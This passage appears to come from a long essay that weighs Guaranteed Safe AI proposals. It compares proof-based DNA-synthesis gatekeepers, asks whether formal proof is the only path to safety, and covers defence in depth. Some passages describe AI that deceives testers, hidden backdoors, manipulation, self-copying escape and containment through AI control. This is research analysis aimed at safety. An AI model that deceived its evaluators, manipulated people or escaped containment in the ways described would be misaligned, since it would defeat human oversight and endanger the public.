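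Under Ammann's longer-term plan, machines would refuse fewer useful products. Researchers would build up a collection of antibodies against suspicious proteins, and machines would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody could be found. Hospitals would need to be able to produce the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for outbreaks. Ammann says this is too hard for current capabilities. The plan would also change the guarantee from a claim that a virus can't infect anyone to a claim that doctors could stop it in time, which depends on hospitals and supply chains as well as proteins.

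### A risk limit for each order

Bengio's general method suggests a different machine, though he did not propose this design himself. The gatekeeper would apply a risk limit like his to each order, using theories about what the sequence does.

The theories could also cover the customer. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that suppliers can screen both what is ordered and who orders it. A gatekeeper might accept an order from a known vaccine laboratory that it would refuse from a stranger. Checking the customer comes close to the ambitious task that Dalrymple and colleagues set, since the risk of "harmful applications" depends partly on what the buyer intends to do.

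The limit would have to be very low. Suppose the world's machines fill a million orders a year and people accept a 1% chance that any of those orders causes serious harm. A limit of one in 100 million per order would be enough, because a million such risks add up to at most 1%.

Suppose somebody orders a new sequence and there are only two theories about it. Under one it is harmless, and under the other it has a 50% chance of causing serious harm. If the gatekeeper averages over the theories, it can accept the order only if the dangerous theory has a weight of at most two in 100 million. If it uses the worst plausible theory instead, it refuses the order whenever the dangerous theory counts as plausible.

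There may be enough evidence to accept a sequence that laboratories have used safely for decades, but there will rarely be enough for a new one, so the gatekeeper would block much of the same research as the approved list would. People could raise the limit, but Dickson objected to a 1% bound with a synthesiser in mind.

### Screening software that follows its specification

The component programme would start with the software that already screens orders. The proof described here is again extrapolated from the programme's general method. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, such software compares each order with databases of sequences of concern, typically linked to toxins or pathogens. Once a person has specified what counts as a match, Tegmark's vericoding could produce the program and a proof that it rejects every order that matches an entry in the database.

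A machine with an approved list refuses any sequence that isn't on the list, whereas one with screening software accepts any sequence that doesn't match a known hazard. With screening software, researchers can order new sequences without waiting for a board, but the proof doesn't protect against dangers missing from the database.

The software also refuses harmless orders. According to the MIT Media Lab, so many sequences resemble those of potential bioweapons that screening flags innocent orders, which human experts then have to examine. If the software flags 1% of 100,000 harmless orders and experts need half an hour for each flagged order, they spend 500 hours on them. A proof of correctness wouldn't reduce that work, because the software would be applying the matching rule exactly as written.

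Formal methods have already revealed a flaw in SecureDNA, a real screening system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports the first formal analysis of the system's two main protocols. SecureDNA is designed for honest laboratories that want to screen their orders for known hazards. Omohundro's machine is also meant to stop an owner who doesn't want to screen anything, so it needs much more from its hardware.

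### The four guarantees compared

The limit of one in 100 million comes from the example above. All four guarantees also assume that the machine enforces the decision and matches its design.

| | Approved list (hardware programme) | No infection (world-model programme) | Risk limit (Bayesian programme) | Verified screening (component programme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed statement | The machine makes only sequences that the board has signed. | No virus that the machine makes can infect a person. | Each order that the machine fills has at most a one-in-100-million probability of causing serious harm. | The software rejects every order that matches the hazard database under the written rule. |
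| Further assumptions | Nobody can forge a signature or steal the board's key. | The model includes every way into a human cell. | The true theory has enough weight, and the computed weights are accurate. | The proof checker and the computer work correctly. |
| What it wrongly refuses | Harmless sequences that the board hasn't approved | Useful products that enter cells, such as some gene therapies | Harmless new sequences with too little evidence | Harmless sequences that resemble known hazards |
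| What it misses | Dangerous sequences that the board approved by mistake | Harm that doesn't involve infection | Dangers that no theory predicts | Dangers missing from the database |
| Who must be trusted | The board and the machine's manufacturer | The biologists who build and audit the model | Whoever chooses the theories, their prior weights and the limit | Whoever maintains the database and writes the matching rule |

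Omohundro and Ammann could both call their machines "provably safe", but Omohundro's proof would be about whether the board had approved a sequence, and Ammann's about whether the sequence was harmful. A machine that made an infectious virus the board had approved for vaccine research would satisfy Omohundro's theorem but violate Ammann's. The reverse would be true of a machine that made a harmless sequence nobody had approved. Showing that nobody can model infection well enough would refute Ammann's claim but not Omohundro's. A thief who extracted the board's key would defeat Omohundro's machine, but the theft would have no bearing on whether infection can be modelled.

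All four answers also depend on people's judgement about what is dangerous. The approved list clearly does, and verified screening needs a similar group of experts. Microsoft reports that government databases aren't organised by sequence, so an international consortium of DNA suppliers has been working on a shared sequence database. In 2025 the consortium set up a separate body to develop a list of what screening systems should catch. A proof can show that software applies this list correctly, but not that the list is complete.

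### Combining them in one machine

Some of these guarantees can be combined. The board could require a proof that a virus can't infect people before signing its sequence, and the machine could provably refuse any unsigned sequence. Together, the two theorems would show that the machine makes only viruses that can't infect people. This conclusion holds only if the hardware and the biological model are both right. If the board made exceptions for vaccine research, the conclusion wouldn't cover them.

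Verified software could check the signatures and compare each order with the hazard database. The second check would catch some of the board's mistakes, provided the people who maintain the database hadn't made the same ones.

The Bayesian estimate is harder to include in a proof. The board could use it to choose sequences for closer examination, but the board's signature would certify only that the estimate was below the limit, not that it was correct. Tegmark and Omohundro's research challenges include a possible remedy, which is to prove that a program has learned correctly from specified data and that the probability of an undesirable outcome is below a set limit. So far this seems feasible only when the theories are few and explicit.

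Each additional check also refuses more harmless orders. If the infection check refuses 5% of them and the risk limit refuses 8%, a machine that requires orders to pass both refuses between 8% and 13%, depending on how much the refusals overlap. A machine that accepted orders passing either check would refuse at most 5%, but it would make every dangerous sequence that either check missed.

Building the combined machine would still leave other machines without these protections. SecureDNA's long-term strategy is to push for laws that require screening of all DNA synthesis orders, and Omohundro's approved list would need a similar requirement for the machines themselves. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

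## Is formal proof the only path to safety or one layer among several?

A DNA machine could combine a proof about signatures with a Bayesian estimate and a human review. Tegmark and Omohundro would trust only the proof against a hostile superintelligence. Their 2023 paper is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Other proponents of GS AI make weaker claims, some of them much weaker.

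### From "only path" to "worth investing in"

Tegmark and Omohundro make two claims under this title. The first is that proof is the only path that guarantees control over AGI. This is almost true by definition, because they regard mathematical proof as the only absolutely trustworthy information. Even if it is true, an AI without a proof might do no harm. The second claim is that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and this is a prediction that needs an argument.

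In the abstract of the joint paper, Dalrymple and colleagues promise to argue that GS AI is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. In the conclusion, they say only that it "may be necessary". They argue mainly against testing, which always assumes that later situations will resemble the tested ones. A deceptive AI could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Somebody could have planted a backdoor that, for cryptographic reasons, is very hard to find without knowing what triggers it. Powerful AI will also change the world and so create situations that nobody has tested. They therefore expect that strong guarantees will require a world model for AI that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse.

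These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they don't show that every other method fails. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that a better theory of how neural networks generalise could make test results much more informative. In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann called a model-based approach one way to go beyond testing and said she wasn't sure it was the only one. And what the joint paper calls necessary doesn't have to be a formal proof, since its definition also accepts estimates like Bengio's.

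In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro restated his view that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal verification, and that a complex system without a proof of its safety properties is very likely unsafe. This is weaker than saying formal proof is the only path to safety, because formal verification could be one ingredient in a very different plan. But it is stricter than the joint paper, because it would exclude a gatekeeper that relies only on an asymptotic estimate.

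He blames the poor state of computer security on experts who preferred "sloppy" design, and especially on a 1979 paper by three leading computer scientists that he thinks set the field back decades. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and reuse its proof, which nobody would do with long, tedious proofs about programs. Mechanical proof checkers have largely resolved this objection for proofs, but specifications still need colleagues to read them and notice what is missing.

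Ammann claims the least. She argues that GS AI is worth serious investment and that none of the criticisms she has seen refutes this. She doesn't claim that it will succeed, or that it is "a full or general panacea". Someone could agree with her and still think Tegmark and Omohundro are wrong that formal proof is the only path to safety.

### Would a capable AI find every flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for necessity runs roughly as follows:

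1. If no proof rules out a certain kind of harm, there is some way to cause it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will find that way.
3. Some such AI will be hostile, or hostile people will control it, and it will cause the harm.
4. People therefore need systems for which a proof of safety exists. They also need to check the proof, because a capable adversary can fake any weaker evidence.

The link between proofs and flaws comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. For example, suppose a door controller has ten on/off switches, so it has 1,024 possible states. One can follow every possible input from the initial state and list the states the controller can reach. If the list includes a state in which the door opens for a stranger, the route to that state is an attack. If it doesn't, the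 list is a proof that no such attack exists.

A proof always exists for a flawless controller, but people may not know it. One kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, too many to list, and a shorter proof may take years to find. A program that nobody has verified can therefore be perfectly safe. Omohundro's later version allows for this by calling unverified programs "very likely" unsafe. He is probably right about large programs, since the people who tested CompCert found errors in all the other compilers they tried.

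The claim that a capable AI will find the flaw is the weakest part of the argument. In their introduction, Tegmark and Omohundro call this "very likely" if no proof of safety exists. Later, when they argue from Gödel's theorem, they write more cautiously that a powerful AI "may well find that way". A flaw can exist and still be extremely hard to find. For example, guessing a random 128-bit key would unlock whatever it protects, but an AI making 10^18 guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key. It might discover a shortcut through the encryption, though nobody knows whether one exists.

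The joint paper's hidden backdoor is a similar case. If finding it requires solving an infeasible mathematical problem, neither testers nor an AI that doesn't know the trigger can find it, so the danger comes from whoever planted it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also cite a theoretical result that if training makes a language model's bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, there are prompts that will bring it out. This again doesn't mean that an attacker will find one, but in practice attackers have often found them quickly, as ChatGPT's first users did.

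An attacker also needs an opportunity to search. An AI can try millions of attacks on a copy of a public program without anyone noticing, but it can't do that with a guarded laboratory whose procedures it doesn't know. If each attempt on the laboratory has a 50% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that ten attempts go unnoticed is about 1 in 1,000. The premise is therefore quite strong for widely used software and weaker for places where a failed attack is likely to be noticed.

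If the premise is completely true and the AI finds every flaw that no proof excludes, then proof is necessary, but any proof with a gap is insufficient, and most proofs have gaps. A proof excludes only the harms that its specification mentions, and only in the machine that its model describes. For example, proofs about memory didn't exclude Rowhammer before engineers knew about it. An AI that finds every remaining flaw would find effects like this, along with every omission in the specification.

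Tegmark and Omohundro want to close the gaps by extending proofs down to physics. If they close every gap, their conclusion stands. But until then, their argument gives people no reason to feel safe from an AI that can find every flaw. If the AI finds only some of the flaws, incomplete proofs are useful, but so are other safeguards.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety. It recommends defence in depth, also known as the "Swiss cheese" approach, which layers many safeguards. Each layer has holes, but a danger gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up.

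Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss one plan in 1,000, which may be good enough against accidents. But if a hostile AI can try 1,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If formally verified software makes 900 of those plans impossible, the chance falls to about 10%. Without the other three safeguards, though, the remaining 100 plans would all succeed.

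Tegmark and Omohundro say that supporters of other approaches owe people a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success. That standard could lead to a bad choice. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A method that is certain to halve the risk doesn't guarantee safety, but it reduces the risk to 10%. A method that would eliminate the risk, but has only a one-in-ten chance of being ready in time, reduces it to 18%. People should give up other methods for proof only if proof is feasible soon enough, not just because it is better in principle.

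### Which AI is each programme supposed to withstand?

How many flaws an AI finds depends on its abilities, and the proponents have very different systems in mind. Ammann says GS AI is for systems more capable than those that could substantially help rogue actors cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. An AI in this range might manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself to other computers like malware, or improve itself through its own research.

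She wants GS AI to let people contain such a system and still get useful work out of it, rather than change its goals. She compares this with AI control, a field of research on using powerful AI systems that nobody trusts.

The upper limit makes sense because a world model can include only known physics. An AI that discovered a new effect might use it to do something the model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that current theories are probably completely accurate in some domains and that the specification can require a system to stay within them. This would help against unknown effects at extreme energies, for example, as long as physicists have drawn the boundary in the right place.

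Manipulation is a problem well below the upper limit. One commenter on Ammann's post, who described themselves as generally a fan of formal verification, strongly expected GS AI would not handle it. Another suggested modeling people cautiously, by assuming that nobody can be manipulated with N bits of information or fewer. The AI would convey at most one bit per use, and people would stop using it after N uses. If N were 1,000 and people asked 50 questions a day, they would have to stop after 20 days.

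This is an ingenious over-approximation of human psychology, but nobody knows a safe value for N. The commenter acknowledged this and added that the limit should depend on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year.

The joint paper makes a more ambitious claim than Ammann does. It presents GS AI as a way to solve the technical problem of AI safety "in general", including for systems more intelligent than people. The four programmes differ even more.

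| Programme | The AI it is meant for | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| World-model programme, as Ammann describes it | A dangerous AI that people contain and don't trust, but that can't discover new physics by computation alone | Manipulation, or an effect that the model leaves out |
| Hardware programme | A hostile AI of any intelligence | An unprotected computer, a physical attack or a bad specification |
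| Bayesian programme | A predictor without goals of its own, which also checks the actions of other AI systems | Hidden goals, or a danger that the predictor underestimates |
| Component programme | An AI that writes programs and proofs, which nobody needs to trust | Harm that the specification allows, or actions that don't go through the proof checker |

The hardware programme's claim to cover any intelligence depends on several premises about hardware, specifications and worldwide adoption that mathematics can't guarantee.

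Part of the argument that proof is necessary doesn't apply to Bengio's plan for an AI without goals. Such an AI has no reason to look for flaws, so people may not need to exclude every flaw by proof. But this helps only with his own AI. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that an anonymous hacker turned an open-source chatbot into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It failed, but somebody could try the same with a far more capable model. When Bengio's predictor has to check the actions of a hostile AI, that AI can exploit any danger the predictor underestimates.

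For proofs about components, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that isn't very dangerous. It would interact only with a theorem prover and could only add formal facts to a library. Its training data would contain only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and wouldn't learn to talk to people about anything else. They think this would limit its potential to seek power.

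Developers have often used general-purpose AI systems instead of isolated provers. GPT-5.3 Codex and the AI that translated the compression library zlib both have knowledge well beyond mathematics. Their proofs are no less reliable, because a proof checker accepts only valid ones. However, a general-purpose AI can do harm in more ways than an isolated prover, for example if somebody also gives it access to their email.

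### Easy examples and frightening ones

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proponents drafted the joint paper. They offered him co-authorship, but he doesn't believe the core claims. He complained that advocates base their case that GS AI is feasible on closed fields, but base their case that it is important on general AI. He also complained that they present GS AI as a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice irresponsible and inadequate.

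The second complaint is weaker, because a car maker can think crash tests are inadequate on their own and still want to combine them with better engineering. The complaint about feasibility and importance is more serious, and the texts partly support it.

Tegmark and Omohundro make both arguments in the same paper, so the problem isn't only disagreement between advocates. They argue that proof is important because of the risk of extinction and the threat of superintelligent adversaries, but their examples of what people can already specify include logins, blockchains and privacy protocols. They acknowledge the difference, describing these as easier problems to solve before worrying about a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct". But they then say that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies or invents bioweapons must impose those requirements on it. They leave people to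 write these requirements, with help from AGI.

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight example applications, from translating code to stabilising the climate, and say that some are much more ambitious than others. In one, a household robot must ensure that no harm comes to people. The world model they list for it covers home layouts, tasks and the constraints on the robot, but doesn't mention people. Any proof that the robot never harms anyone would need a model of how people move and what injures them, so the example makes the task look much easier than it is.

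Ammann is clearer in her own post, where she says which fields suit GS AI and excludes chatbots. But her examples of feasible applications are power grids and supply chains, while the AI that makes guarantees necessary can manipulate people and escape.

The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that a general AI can work on a closed problem. Suppose people lock such an AI in a secure computer and ask it for the cheapest schedule for 200 power stations that keeps every transmission line within its limit. The AI may know a lot about chemistry and psychology, but only the schedule leaves the computer, and the proof is about the schedule. The two arguments are compatible, because people need the proof when the AI is general and they don't trust it, and they can get it when the problem is closed.

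The reply works only if the secure computer stays secure and people use the AI in this way. Suppose an AI spends 5% of its working hours on such closed problems and every hour carries the same risk. Perfect proofs about the closed problems would then reduce total risk by only 5%. Verified infrastructure could reduce it further by protecting people from what the AI does elsewhere, but nobody has shown by how much. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore wrong if he means that the two arguments are inconsistent, but he is right that the feasible applications cover only a small part of the danger that makes GS AI seem important.

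He also called GS AI "vaporware", a product announced but not delivered, and asked for a demonstration project. A commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the joint paper, and pointed out that ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have trained verifiable AI controllers. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal are a real demonstration for software, so the accusation is now out of date for verified programs, but not for a general AI that controls physical systems under a proof.

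### What does "guaranteed" promise?

Another discussion under Ammann's post was about the name. A researcher who works on GS AI had described it in a talk as providing some slices of Swiss cheese, not "one magic bullet". The researcher wrote that if other people agreed, "guaranteed-safe ai is a misnomer", because nobody associates a guarantee with slices full of holes.

Ammann didn't think of GS AI as a Swiss cheese approach and asked why anyone would. This surprised the researcher, because Ammann had written that GS AI was no panacea, and anything short of a panacea seemed to the researcher to be Swiss cheese. A third person suggested that the two were talking about different things. On this reading, Ammann meant that GS AI isn't Swiss cheese by itself, though a larger set of safety measures that includes it could be.

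The researcher's two options leave out a method that is fully reliable but has a narrow purpose. A bridge guaranteed to carry ten tonnes does nothing about drunk drivers, but that isn't a flaw in the bridge. Similarly, a proof about a program can be complete even if the program is only a small part of what makes an AI dangerous.

For physical systems, though, the researcher has a point. Ammann's post recommends runtime monitors and backup controllers as "additional layers of defence" in case the world model is wrong. Engineers add such layers because they expect the first one to have gaps. A proof still has an advantage over most other layers, because its stated assumptions show engineers where many of its gaps are. If a proof about a power grid assumes that a sensor works, they can add a second sensor. A test gives them much less idea of where to look, because its gaps are all the situations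 that nobody tried.

Researchers often use the word "guarantee" for something less than certainty. In learning theory, for example, a guarantee may be that an algorithm reaches a certain accuracy with at least 95% probability. Ammann says GS AI doesn't promise "100% safety", and Martínez Suñé had already told Dickson that it doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

This justifies the word "guarantee" better than the phrase "guaranteed safe". If engineers prove that an AI has at most a 10% chance of causing a disaster, they have guaranteed a limit on the risk, but hardly anyone would call the AI safe. Whether the AI is safe depends on how low the limit is, which harms it covers and how far people trust the model.

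Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, said he was always looking for ways to make AI so safe that people no longer needed to worry about it. When he asked what GS AI could promise, Goldhaber talked about calibrated estimates of failure rates in a specific area. Labenz welcomed this as a step from philosophy to engineering. But someone who knew only the name "guaranteed safe AI" would probably expect it to make AI safe enough to stop worrying about.

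### Stopping without asking for a proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are at least as worried about superintelligence as Tegmark and Omohundro, and they want the world to stop trying to build it. But on the book's website, they answer the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" with a plain no.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the world works. They cite the Rowhammer attack as a reason not to expect too much from proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention formally verified systems that attackers defeated through the physical properties of the hardware, but they take such attacks as a reason to extend proofs to the hardware.

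Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a proof would be worth it, even if one were possible. They accept that society takes justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seat belts, which a cautious driver might stop to repair.

Their position shows that someone can be extremely worried without demanding a proof. Suppose one person accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe, and another accepts only systems with a proof of safety. If both think the present risk is 90%, both want to stop. They would disagree only if the risk later seemed to have fallen below 1% but nobody could prove the system safe. The second person would then need a further argument for insisting on a proof, such as the claim that a capable AI will find any remaining flaw.

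The first person also has a problem, because someone has to establish that the risk has fallen below 1%. Good test results aren't enough if an AI may be deceiving its testers. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue for stopping now without solving this problem, but anyone who wanted to start again would need to solve it. A model-based estimate might be part of the solution, even if it fell well short of a proof.

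Countries that agreed to stop would also want to check that the others had stopped, and signed receipts for computation, like those from flexHEG chips, could help. The receipts don't show whether an AI is safe, so Yudkowsky and Soares could support them without believing that anyone will ever prove a superintelligence safe.
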